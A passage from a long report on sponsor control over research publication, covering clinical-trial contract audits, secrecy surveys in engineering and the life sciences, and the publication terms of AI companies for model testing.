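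Researchers have studied three separate questions: which terms universities say they would accept, which terms trial documents contain, and how often sponsors use the power those terms give them. The answers can differ, because researchers can be bound by a veto that their university prohibits, as Betty Dong was, and a sponsor can have a veto without ever using it.

### What medical schools say they would accept

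For *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005), Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert asked the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at all 122 American medical schools which clauses their offices would approve. Administrators at 107 schools (88%) took part in the 2004 survey. Of these, 93% said they would not let a sponsor suppress results, and 96% said they would let a sponsor review a paper for a limited time, most often up to 60 days. On both points, the schools' stated positions were close to the university standard.

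The administrators disagreed much more about who writes the paper and who controls the data.

| Clause | Would allow | Would not allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor bars investigators from sharing data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |

A sponsor that drafts the paper has less need of a veto, because it can choose the emphasis and wording before the academic authors see anything. Half the schools would have let sponsors draft the paper, although nearly all refused to allow outright suppression. Mello told PsychiatryOnline (*Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship*, 2005) that institutions should share more about their legal relationships with sponsors so that they could agree on standards.

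The survey answers describe what an office would approve, and administrators have some reason to make their own offices sound strict. Offices may also compromise in a particular negotiation. In the survey, 69% of administrators described pressure to compromise on contract language because of competition for research money. Clinical investigators may be more willing to compromise than the offices that negotiate for them. When researchers later asked investigators similar questions, a relatively large proportion were willing to give sponsors considerable control over the release of results.

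### What signed contracts contain

Before Mello's survey, Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University studied what medical schools' contracts actually included in *A National Survey of Provisions in Clinical-Trial Agreements* (2002). Between November 2001 and January 2002, they interviewed officials at 108 of the 122 medical schools about contracts for multicenter trials, which enroll patients at several hospitals. They compared the answers with new guidelines from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading medical journals.

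For each protection in the guidelines, the researchers calculated a score for every school and reported the median. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence*, the university's summary of the study, treats these scores as percentages of contracts:

- The median was 1% for a requirement that the authors of a multicenter report have access to all the trial's data. The middle half of the schools ranged from 0% to 21%.
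- It was below 1% for a guarantee that the results would be published, and also for an independent committee to oversee publications.
- It was 40% for provisions on editorial control of the multicenter paper.

Institutions that coordinated a whole trial did better. About half of their contracts required access to all the data.

Schulman and colleagues counted protections, not vetoes, and a contract that does not guarantee publication does not necessarily forbid it. A hospital's contract could pass all four tests of the university standard and still score zero on access to the full data, because none of the tests concerns data from other hospitals. The journal editors had issued their guidelines only weeks before the interviews began. The median school had signed 103 site contracts in the previous year, so many of the contracts that officials had in mind must have predated the guidelines.

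The missing access still mattered because a single site almost never has enough patients to produce statistically significant results, as the study's senior author, Robert Califf, pointed out. Officials did not seem to think they could demand more. Schulman said institutions felt "almost powerless in these contracts", according to KFF Health News' *Researchers Say They Have Little Input in Studies Sponsored by Drug Companies*.

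Schulman's team relied on what officials reported and did not read the contracts. The Toronto hospitals that reformed their rules after the Olivieri dispute read 152 of theirs and found no right to suppress results in any of them. *Early Toronto experience with new standards for industry-sponsored clinical research* (Naylor, 2002) gives a confidence interval that puts the true share as high as about 2.4%. Most of the contracts limited publication delays to six months or less. Those that exceeded the hospitals' limits were mainly for multicenter trials, where an early paper from one site could appear before the main report.

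The committee that runs a multicenter trial has a separate agreement with the sponsor, and Toronto's contract managers also found that participating hospitals could not tell whether that agreement let the sponsor control the main paper. The Toronto hospitals therefore began asking sponsors for assurance that it did not. They also wanted each site to be free to publish if the main manuscript was unreasonably late, for example more than 12 months after all the sites had finished. Naylor acknowledged that other academic centers had not taken this position and that some sponsors might think it went too far.

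The audit is weak evidence about the contracts that hospitals elsewhere were signing, since Toronto had changed its rules only a few months earlier.

### What trial protocols contain

Other researchers examined protocols, which are easier to obtain than contracts. But the contract governs the research, not the protocol that the ethics board approved, Schulman told Relias Media in *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections*. A hospital may negotiate a better publication clause than the one in the sponsor's protocol, or accept a worse one.

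Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined 44 protocols for industry-initiated trials that ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other constraints, such as a requirement that the sponsor review the paper, so 40 of the 44 (91%) had some constraint. Their paper, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, is the Danish version of a research letter in *JAMA*.

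The researchers also read 44 protocols from 2004. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post summarizing the letter, reports that 61% had sponsor ownership or approval and another 32% had other constraints. The increase from 50% to 61% is only five protocols. Unlike the 2004 group, the 1994–95 group included only trials that had led to a publication, so it would have excluded any trial whose sponsor had blocked every paper.

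The share of true vetoes is uncertain because ownership and approval are counted together, and ownership alone does not forbid publication. The Danish researchers nonetheless concluded that sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the earlier trials and could have used practical or legal obstacles to hinder it in most of the others. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reported that a national drug industry body publicly attacked the researchers' integrity and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. Later audits by other teams also found constraints in about nine out of ten industry trials.

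The largest of these audits is Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues' *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016). They read 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between January 2000 and November 2003. Of the 456 protocols that included terms on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to disapprove or at least review papers, 39 placed no constraint on the investigators, and 24 referred to separate agreements that the researchers could not see.

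The 86% is a share of the protocols that mentioned publication. The share of all 647 protocols is 61%, although those with no publication terms may have left them to the contract. More importantly, Kasenda and colleagues counted vetoes together with ordinary reviews, which the university standard accepts, so their study does not show how many sponsors had approval rights.

Three published protocols would all count toward the combined 86%, but they restrict publication to different degrees. In *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen*, the sponsor has 60 days to review a paper and can request up to 60 more for a patent application, but it "does not have the right to suppress information". Investigators must wait to publish until the main results are out. In *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, a trial of a treatment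 for back pain, nobody but the sponsor may publish results without its prior written consent. *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, the protocol for a trial in patients with the nerve disease ALS, also requires the sponsor's written approval for publication.

Restrictions depended heavily on who sponsored the trial. When a company was the formal sponsor, 92% of the protocols with publication terms gave it at least a right of review. When the investigator was the sponsor and a company provided only drugs, partial funding or other help, the figure was 26%. The second group had only 39 trials, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

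In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (2012), Andreas Lundh and colleagues studied 69 industry trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. They found that the sponsor could influence publication in 93% of the trials, mostly because its employees were co-authors. Only three protocols (4%) gave the sponsor an explicit right of approval. The 4% figure is probably too low for trials in general, since all 69 were published in a leading journal and ten protocols referred to separate agreements.

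Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) appear to have done the most recent audit, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. They used freedom-of-information requests to obtain protocols, publication agreements and other documents for 42 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. Companies fully sponsored 32 of the trials and partly supported the other 10.

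Investigators faced explicit constraints on publication in 30 of the 42 trials (71%), including 29 of the 32 that companies fully sponsored (91%). Paludan-Müller and colleagues also separated the constraints by type, which makes their results more useful than a single total:

- The sponsor could review papers in all 30 trials.
- Investigators had to wait a specified period before publishing in 22.
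- The sponsor could delay publication in 21.
- Investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13, or 31% of the full sample. In another 14 they could ignore the comments.

A contract that requires researchers to comply with the sponsor's comments fails the university standard, because the researcher no longer makes the final decision. The sponsor could remove an unwelcome conclusion without refusing publication. The 31% is therefore the best available estimate of how often documents give the sponsor something close to a veto, but it comes from 13 trials approved in one country, Denmark. Most of these trials also had sites elsewhere, and the researchers knew of no reason why trials approved there should be unusual.

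| Audit | Trials | Any constraint or influence | Closest measure of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 industry trials, 1994–95 | 91% | 50%, sponsor owns data or approves papers |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 industry trials, 2004 | 93% | 61%, same measure |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 417 industry-sponsored trials with publication terms, 2000–03 | 92% | Not separated from review |
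| *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* | 69 industry trials published 2008–09 | 93%, mostly through co-authorship | 4%, explicit approval |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 32 fully industry-sponsored trials, 2012–13 | 91% | 31% of all 42 trials, must comply with comments |

The totals are consistently about 90%, but they count even a 30-day review as a restriction. Estimates of how often sponsors had something like a veto range from 4% to 61% because the researchers counted different things. These figures suggest that sponsors often had more power than the university standard allows, but they don't show that nine out of ten could stop a paper.

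No audit seems to cover trials approved after March 2013, so it is unclear whether the terms have improved since. Getting the documents is slow, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from publishing detailed examples. Journals now publish some protocols in full, including their publication terms. A new audit could begin with those, although sponsors that agree to publish a protocol may not be typical.

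### What readers and patients learn

Journal articles rarely reveal these terms. None of the articles from the 1994–95 Danish trials mentioned the constraints on publication. Kasenda and colleagues found 388 full articles from their 647 trials, and only 98 of them (25%) mentioned any agreement about publication.

In 268 cases, the published article could be compared with the protocol's terms. In 240 of these, the protocol gave the company a right to disapprove or review papers. Only 45 of the 240 articles reported such a right. Another 177 did not mention an agreement, and 18 suggested that the authors had been free of constraints. Some of those 18 statements may be accurate, because a contract could have given the authors more freedom than the protocol did. But when an article does not mention an agreement, readers cannot conclude that the sponsor had no control.

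Statements about access to data have the same problem. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) reports that the protocols for 67 of the 69 *Lancet* trials had no information on whether academic authors could see the data, while the articles for 64 indicated that at least one could. Its survey also found five trials whose lead academic author denied having the access that the article described.

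In the 2021 Danish audit, none of the consent documents for the 30 trials with publication constraints mentioned those constraints. Many people join trials partly to contribute to medical knowledge, and Paludan-Müller and colleagues argue that participants cannot give fully informed consent without knowing that a company may control what is published. The researchers would prefer to ban the constraints altogether.

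### How often sponsors use the power

Rasmussen and colleagues surveyed lead academic authors about 200 trials that companies had fully funded and that leading medical journals had published between July 2014 and April 2017. Eighty authors (40%) answered at least some of the questions. Of these, 63 had signed an agreement with the company, and 46 of those agreements included terms on publication.

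Only three of the 80 authors (4%) reported that the company had delayed publication. Nine (11%) reported disagreements, mostly about the trial's design or how to report it, which they generally described as minor. One author wrote that the company wanted to "postpone and change the wording", and another mentioned a further report that the sponsor had not approved. Most (67) were already working with the company again or would do so.

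The survey covered only published trials, so the low figure for delays does not account for papers that sponsors blocked. Almost all of the sample came from three prestigious journals, where companies usually have good reason to want a paper to appear. The 60% of authors who did not answer may have had different experiences, although their trials had similar characteristics.

Sponsors may also influence publication without using a contractual power. Company employees co-authored 173 of the 200 articles (87%). Eight survey respondents volunteered that their contracts let the company review the manuscript but not approve it. Six of those eight papers had company co-authors, and because co-authors normally have to agree to a paper, the company had an indirect right of approval. Fifty-two authors reported that academics alone had the final say, but 40 of their papers also had company co-authors.

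Industry involvement in authorship and data analysis remained common in more recent trials. Among the 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 59% had at least one industry author, and in 21% only industry analysts analyzed the data. An audit of publication clauses would not detect this kind of influence.

However, academics may get more access to trial data than their contracts guarantee. In the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, 79% of respondents reported having access to the entire dataset, although Schulman had found that a median of 1% of contracts required it. The groups are not directly comparable, because the lead author of a major paper is likely to get more access than an investigator at one of a hundred sites. Some respondents also used "access" loosely. One could request any analysis but could not use the database, which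 stayed with the sponsor.

Publication rates provide another rough check on how often companies stop papers. Kasenda and colleagues followed 647 trials to April 2013, by which time 60% of the industry-sponsored trials and 60% of the investigator-sponsored trials had led to a full article. If companies had often used their much greater contractual powers to stop papers, the industry rate might have been lower. Among trials with known publication terms, 61% of the restricted ones and 72% of the unrestricted ones had led to an article, but only 39 were unrestricted. The researchers did not ask investigators whether a sponsor had interfered, and trials go unpublished for many other reasons.

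Funders other than companies also interfere. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed authors of published trials on smoking, diet, exercise, sexual health and substance use, and received answers about 104 of 208 trials. Of the 98 authors who answered the relevant questions, 18 (18%) reported that a funder had tried to suppress or influence the findings in at least one of seven ways. Most commonly, the funder was reluctant to have results published that it considered unfavorable, which 9% reported.

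None of those reports concerned a trial funded only by industry. The rate was highest, at 28%, for government agencies whose main business was not research, such as ministries and local councils. The survey shows that a funder with a stake in the results can exert pressure whether or not it is a business. It does not show that companies behave better than governments, because the sample had few industry-funded trials and again included only published trials. The survey also did not record whether a reluctant funder stopped a paper.

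The most direct evidence about unpublished trials comes from interviews with 21 investigators, nearly all cancer doctors, conducted in 2023 for *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* (Lucassen, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025). They worked on early trials of new drugs, which often end when the company abandons the drug. Several described companies that had moved the staff to other projects and had no money or time for a paper. One thought that most companies did not object to the results becoming public but had turned their attention elsewhere.

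Contracts did not help much in these cases. Another investigator said that companies usually promise in the contract to publish, but that these promises are "never, ever upheld" and doctors lack the knowledge and resources to sue. The freedom to publish that universities negotiate would not necessarily solve this problem either, because an investigator who is free to write the paper may still need the company's data from 30 other hospitals and somebody to analyze it.

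The interviews cannot establish how common any of this is, because the lead researchers chose people they had worked with and invited them with an email stating that results increasingly went unpublished. The interviews do suggest that counts of vetoes and delays capture only some of the ways a sponsor's decisions keep results out of journals.

### What reporting laws have changed

When Dong signed her contract, a sponsor could keep the results almost completely from the public by blocking the paper. That is harder now for many drug trials. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain require sponsors to publish a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, according to Lucassen and colleagues. American sponsors post the summary on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and the European Union has used a new registry since January 2023.

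Registration also makes a missing result easier to notice, because outsiders can see that the trial took place and ask what happened to it. Before public registries, often only the sponsor, the investigators and an ethics committee knew that an unpublished trial existed.

These laws require the sponsor to post a summary of results but do not give the investigator a right to publish. A company could post the summary and still enforce a contract that stops her from writing a paper about the trial. The summary would include the main numbers, but not her interpretation of them or any further analysis that the company did not want. An investigator who thinks a drug is less safe than the sponsor believes would still depend on her contract's publication clause to explain why in a journal.

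Compliance is also incomplete. As of 2022, about 81% of trials on the EU register had met their obligation to report results, as had 77% of those on ClinicalTrials.gov by March 2024. Registration has had gaps too. Paludan-Müller and colleagues looked for 1,401 trials that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and early 2013, but could not find 794 of them in any registry they searched. Some of these may have been registered under descriptions that the researchers could not match, because the committees' website gave few details.

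The largest legal gap concerns phase I trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people. The American reporting law exempts them, partly to protect companies' incentive to invest in new drugs, and the European Medicines Agency exempts them from its policy on making trial information public. Earlier studies found that 49% to 72% of phase I trials led to a peer-reviewed publication. In these trials, the investigator's contract may still determine whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

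## Restrictions and delays in other fields

Ethics committees do not review most research in engineering, chemistry or computing, so outsiders have no protocols to audit. The evidence on publication restrictions in these fields comes mainly from surveys of research-center directors, company managers and academics, though a few outsiders have also obtained and read contracts. Much of this evidence is old, and the main surveys of sponsored research describe conditions between 1990 and 2008.

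### Research centers that let companies delay papers

In the early 1990s, a team at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed American research centers that take money from companies. Cohen, Florida and Goe published the first results in 1994, and Cohen, Florida and Randazzese gave a fuller account in *For Knowledge and Profit* (1996). The team asked 437 universities with industry funding to list their centers, and 92% replied. It identified 1,056 centers that received at least $100,000 a year in outside funding, including some from industry. Of these, 511 completed a detailed questionnaire covering 1990.

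Of the centers, 52.5% reported that participating companies could delay publication. More than a third let companies have information deleted from a paper before submission, and 31% allowed both. Half of the centers funded mostly by industry allowed deletion, compared with 30% of the others.

The survey asked what companies could do, not how often they did it. Its question about deleting "information" could mean the company's own secrets or the center's scientific findings. A center whose contracts met the university standard could have answered yes to both questions, so the figures do not show how many centers gave companies too much power.

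About 41% of the centers sometimes restricted what their staff could tell the general public about a project. The figure was 29% for professors at other universities, 21% for colleagues elsewhere in the same university, and 13% for other faculty in the center itself. A publication clause does little about restrictions on conversation, because it usually covers papers and talks. A doctoral student might be free to publish her thesis but unable to ask a professor down the hall for help with it.

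Governments supplied between 45% and 60% of the centers' money, depending on how one weights the answers, and 86% of the centers received some government support. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless saw a case for the restrictions, because centers that accepted them seemed to produce more technology that companies could use. They described a trade-off between commercial results and open science, except in biotechnology, where centers managed both.

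Later surveys found similar or higher figures. *Delay and secrecy* (Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2011) cites a 2006 study of 130 French public laboratories, in which 55% allowed contract terms that delayed publication and 53% allowed terms that suppressed information. It also cites a 2007 survey of 112 firms involved in licensing university technology, which found delay clauses in 90% of university contracts. The 90% figure is unsurprising, since firms that license inventions have an obvious interest in patents.

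### Secrecy in the life sciences

David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, led several surveys of companies and scientists in the life sciences. In 1994 his team surveyed 210 companies, and it published the results in 1996. Cohen and colleagues report the main figures for companies that supported academic research:

- 82% sometimes required researchers to keep information confidential so that someone could file a patent application.
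- 47% had occasionally required universities to protect confidential information for longer than filing takes.
- 58% typically required more than six months of confidentiality for filing.

NIH judged 30 to 60 days reasonable in the same year, so most of these companies were asking for at least three times as long. But keeping information confidential does not always delay a paper. A company that gives a laboratory an unpublished recipe can reasonably expect the laboratory to protect it for years, and the 47% may include such cases. Such cases less easily explain why 56% of the companies reported that academic research often or sometimes produced information that stayed secret for longer than filing required.

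Blumenthal's team also surveyed more than 2,000 academic life scientists. The results, published in 1997, showed that a fifth had delayed a publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% had done so to slow the spread of "undesired results", or between 5% and 6% of everyone surveyed. According to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, the team meant this category to include both delays that sponsors imposed and self-censorship by scientists.

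In a 2006 follow-up survey, 5% of scientists with industry funding reported a delay of more than six months meant to inhibit the spread of undesired results, compared with 1% of those without it. The researchers thought the problem might be diminishing.

### Publication bans in Germany

The German survey covers more fields and addresses contracts more directly. In 2008 the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim sent an online questionnaire to researchers with doctorates at German universities and public research institutes. The Centre asked whether outside funding had led to a complete ban on publishing research, a partial ban, or a delay "due to contractual agreements".

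Czarnitzki and colleagues analyzed the answers of 856 researchers with outside funding. Of the 341 with at least some industry money, 41% reported a partial or complete ban on publishing and another 9% reported only a delay. Among the 515 whose outside money came entirely from other sponsors, 7% reported a ban and 7% a delay.

The 41% is much higher than the American figures for long delays, partly because the question was broader. A "partial ban" could mean that a company removed its own trade secret from one paper. The questionnaire also had no question about which sponsor had imposed the restriction, and industry supplied only 28% of the average industry-funded researcher's outside budget. Some of the bans may therefore have come from a ministry or another public funder. Still, half of the industry-funded researchers had experienced some restriction, so sponsors did use the powers these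 contracts gave them.

The rates differ greatly between fields. The published averages are detailed enough to calculate how many researchers in each field reported a partial or complete ban:

| Field | Some industry funding | Other outside funding only |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 77 of 129 (60%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |
| Natural sciences | 29 of 73 (40%) | 4 of 177 (2%) |
| Social sciences | 15 of 44 (34%) | 6 of 126 (5%) |
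| Life sciences | 19 of 95 (20%) | 12 of 161 (7%) |

Industry-funded engineers reported bans three times as often as industry-funded life scientists. Most of the American surveys of individual researchers covered only the life sciences, so they may understate how common restrictions are in engineering.

### Government funders

Governments also restrict publication, as the survey of health trials by McCrabb and colleagues showed. Six researchers reported that a funder had asked them to change their conclusions to suit its interests, the most common complaint apart from reluctance to publish. Five reported that a funder had delayed the results until a more favorable time, such as after an election.

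The survey cannot show which government funders interfere most. The rate of reported suppression was 28% for agencies whose main business was not research and 19% for dedicated research agencies, but the numbers were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the authors did not reply. The overall rate, 18% among those who did, would be 9% if none of the non-respondents had experienced suppression and 59% if all of them had.

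Earlier surveys asked about several years of work instead of a single trial. In 2006, 21% of Australian public health researchers reported that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years, most commonly by blocking or significantly delaying a paper or asking for a "sanitised" version. Their contracts may have permitted this, since many Australian government funding agreements require the funder's approval before publication. In 2015, 24% of Canadian federal scientists reported similar pressure, saying they had been asked within the past five years to leave findings out of a report. However, they were government employees, and an employer normally has more control over publication than a sponsor.

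A delay can matter even if the paper eventually appears. McCrabb and colleagues cite a British inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former judge, into delayed government research. Sedley found that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol prices without important findings, because the Department of Health had deliberately held them back. A 90-day limit in the contract might have prevented this, but only if it applied regardless of the department's reason for the delay.

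### Contracts that outsiders obtained

Reading contracts avoids relying on people's memories, but outsiders can read only the contracts they can get. The largest agreements in these collections come from *Big Oil Goes to College*, a 2010 report by the journalist Jennifer Washburn for the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group in Washington. She examined ten agreements between energy companies and American universities, worth from $2.5 million to more than $300 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group challenges independence of research contracts* (2010). DeSmog's *Big Oil Goes to College* reports that the agreements together involved up to 43 companies, 13 universities and two federal laboratories. Washburn had independent legal experts evaluate the agreements, according to the AAUP, an association of American professors.

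In nine of the ten alliances, the universities did not keep an academic majority on the main governing body, and in four the companies fully controlled it. In eight, the sponsors had full control over how faculty research proposals were evaluated and selected, according to Global Exchange's *Is Big Oil Co-Opting Our Universities?*. These powers apply to the choice of research rather than to finished papers, but they still affect publication, because a sponsor that can reject a proposal for an inconvenient study has less need to block the paper. A contract could pass all four tests of the university standard and still give the company this power over proposals.

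The ten agreements are not a representative sample, because they were unusually large and all came from one industry. Washburn would have included more, but many institutions refused to release key documents, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that welcomed the report. The universities that refused may have had worse terms, or they may have been stricter about confidentiality. University representatives immediately disputed the report's conclusions.

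In 2013, the Canadian Association of University Teachers reviewed collaborations between Canadian universities and outside partners and criticized the universities because most of the industry agreements had no specific protection for academic freedom. But a contract without that protection may still have a sound publication clause. The association was not neutral, since it represents professors and had called in 2012 for every agreement to include such protection and a strict 60-day limit on publication delays. A professor who led one of the projects replied that academics who choose to take industry money owe the company some accountability.

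Steele and colleagues obtained their five Coca-Cola agreements under freedom-of-information laws, which mostly cover public institutions and so usually exclude private universities. They were also looking for the influence of a single, already controversial company. The agreements show that universities sometimes sign terms that conflict with the university standard, but not how often.

### How companies use their powers

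Company managers sometimes describe their powers more plainly than the contracts do. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* draws on 2008 interviews with 90 companies, each about an important project with a university. The interviewers found the companies through their own contacts, membership lists and news reports, and most companies described a success. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how control works than of how common it is.

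Japanese companies had the most control over publication. Standard research contracts in Japan let the company restrict publication of joint findings, and about half of the Japanese companies sometimes did so. Of the eight that described exploratory research with no specific product in view, three restricted publications and three more thought they might occasionally do so. In the other three countries, companies sponsoring exploratory research rarely worried about secrecy. One British company had the right to delay papers for up to nine months but had never used it.

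Tension was greater in projects that a company had designed to solve a particular problem. One American engineering firm wanted to keep every detail of a project private, while the university wanted its researchers to publish. They agreed that the firm could review papers before submission. An American manufacturer sponsored work on production processes, which are harder to patent than new materials. The firm's knowledge of its process can be hard to separate from the laboratory's findings, so a firm with the right to delete confidential information may also remove some of the results.

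Some companies avoid the university's rules by not signing a research contract. An American manufacturing software company had not sponsored any university research for ten years. Instead, it paid professors as consultants and took on students as interns so that it would own whatever they invented. A large electronics company officially set up its projects with American universities as consultancies for the same reason. A startup did the same, partly to avoid disputes over publication.

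Consulting contracts suit software research particularly well, because a professor may need little more than a computer and so has less reason to use university laboratories. Many universities never see these contracts, so surveys of sponsored research probably miss some of the strictest terms in computing.

In 2005 several American technology companies and universities agreed on principles under which software inventions from their joint research would be free for anyone to use. If nobody intends to license an invention, one of the usual reasons for delaying a paper no longer applies. But computing companies can also want strong rights. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, 44% of computer hardware centers assigned patents to participating companies, the highest share among the eight technology fields compared.

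### Whether sponsorship causes the delay

Researchers with company funding report more secrecy, but their contracts may not be the reason. A chemist funded by a battery company might publish a year later than a colleague with a government grant for several reasons. The company may have used its contract to delay her. Her discovery may have been patentable, and her university might have held the paper until it filed a patent application, whoever funded the work. Or she may never have minded secrecy much, which made her more willing to accept the company's money.

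Scientists withhold results for many reasons unrelated to a sponsor. *Sharing in Science*, in American Scientist, describes a survey in which about 30% of geneticists had withheld results from other academics before publication at least once in three years. Of these, 75% said that protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, and 67% said the same of protecting their own, but only 21% said so of honoring an agreement with an industry sponsor. Withholding results to protect the ability to publish is meant to be temporary, since the scientist wants to publish them first.

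infoDOCKET's *New Research Article* (2018) describes a survey of 7,103 faculty researchers in nine fields. In seven of those fields, most scientists disclosed results before publication, to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. Habits varied considerably between fields, so a simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored researchers may reflect differences between, say, engineers and mathematicians that existed before any company funding.

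Researchers' personal commercial interests may also matter. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that in another of Blumenthal's surveys, of more than 1,800 life scientists, those who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. A professor who owns shares in a startup has her own reason to keep a result quiet, even if her research contract lets her publish it.

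Patentable subjects are unlikely to explain the fivefold gap between industry-funded and other scientists in the 2006 comparison of delays over undesired results. A patent application gives scientists a reason to delay publishing a promising invention, but little reason to delay a disappointing result. Self-selection could still explain the gap, if scientists who are willing to delay publishing undesired results are also more willing to work with companies.

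In the German data, industry-funded researchers reported more bans than their colleagues in all four fields, so the field of research cannot explain the whole gap. Czarnitzki and colleagues also compared researchers with similar publication records, budgets and numbers of patent applications. The predicted chance of a delay or ban was 29.7%, rather than 25.3%, when industry's share of a researcher's outside budget was about ten percentage points higher.

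Counting patent applications is a reasonable but rough way to adjust for whether researchers work on patentable subjects. Two engineers may have filed the same number of applications even though only one works on a product about to reach the market. Sponsorship may also increase the count, since companies encourage researchers to file.

The study then tries to correct for self-selection in two ways. The first uses age and gender to predict which researchers have any outside funding, and adjusts the estimate for differences between those who have it and those who do not. This reduces the estimated effect of industry's share by 18%, but the effect remains clear. However, the correction addresses the choice to seek any outside money, and does not directly address the more important choice between a company and a public funder.

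The second attempt uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much industry money a researcher takes but has no other connection to secrecy, so it can stand in for random assignment. The researchers in the study had rated how transparently referees judged their proposals to a European Union funding program. Czarnitzki and colleagues reasoned that those who gave low ratings would be more likely to turn to companies, and used the rating and gender as instruments. The estimated effect of industry money on secrecy was still positive, and about two and a half times as large as the estimate without the instruments.

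That larger figure is not reliable. The test used only 542 researchers, and its margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. The two factors also predicted industry funding poorly. Their F-statistic, the usual measure of their strength, was 5.3, and economists commonly look for at least 10. The reasoning behind the rating is also open to question. An engineer whose work is close to a product might accept secrecy for that reason, and might also dislike the referees because they rejected the work as too applied. Czarnitzki and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the relationship is causal.

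In the Japanese interviews, company managers described using a contractual power to restrict papers, so the contract clearly played a part in those cases. Companies in the other countries sponsored similar exploratory research, usually under contracts that protected publication, and rarely complained about those terms. This suggests that many companies restrict papers when the standard contract allows it and accept publication otherwise. But Japan also differs in its patent practice and in how closely companies work with universities, and only 21 of the interviews took place there.

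The surveys and interviews together make it likely that contracts cause some of the delay, but they do not show how much. A better test would compare papers from the same laboratory under different contracts, or a university's papers before and after it changed its policy. Sponsored-programs offices already hold much of the data such a study would need, including the contract terms and, in some cases, the date each manuscript went to the sponsor.

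## Publication terms for testing AI models

Much research on AI needs no research contract. Anyone can study a released model by opening an account, paying for what they use and accepting the company's standard terms online. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks in its standard terms to see papers about released models. Testing an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation, and the evaluator usually signs a contract first. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing.

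### Papers about released models

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, an older, undated page that uses GPT-3 as its example, OpenAI welcomes papers about its API, the interface through which other programs use its models, and wants outsiders to find weaknesses, safety problems and bias. Researchers do not have to send OpenAI a paper in advance or wait for approval. OpenAI asks them to report any safety or security problem immediately through its vulnerability disclosure program, but it does not ask them to hold the paper until the problem is fixed.

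OpenAI adds that it may want to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. Fixing the flaw would be one such action, but the policy does not rule out others, such as suspending the author's account.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain no clause on reviewing papers. The customer owns the model's outputs, which count as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI also gives customers ownership of outputs. The researcher therefore owns her main data, the model's answers, whereas in many drug trials the sponsor owns the data.

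Both companies protect information that they mark as confidential or that the recipient should reasonably recognize as confidential. Answers from a model that anyone can use would hardly qualify, but an unpublished technical note from a company engineer might. Neither company's standard terms contain the ban on publishing without consent that the Toronto professor in the earlier example clicked to accept.

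### Limits in the general business terms

OpenAI's general terms can still cause problems for a paper. The May 2025 version of its Services Agreement bars each party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A paper on how often a model gives wrong medical answers is about the model, but acknowledging that OpenAI supplied free credits, as many journals would require, might count as a statement about the relationship. The sharing policy does not clearly solve this, because the agreement takes precedence if the two conflict. OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, so the clause may have changed.

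OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older version of the same agreement, are less strict. They let customers use OpenAI's name to describe their use of the service if they follow its brand guidelines. Anthropic, by contrast, has dropped a restriction. An earlier version of its terms barred both parties from making public statements about the customer's use of the service without permission. Read literally, that covered any paper reporting test results.

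Other rules restrict the experiment itself. The May 2025 agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what a researcher does when she tests whether a model's safeguards can be defeated. The older *Business Terms* lacked this ban, although both versions prohibit attempts to extract the underlying model and most uses of outputs to build competing ones. Anthropic prohibits reverse engineering and any use that breaks its usage policy. A researcher who breaks one of these rules may still be free to publish, but describing her methods will reveal the breach to the company.

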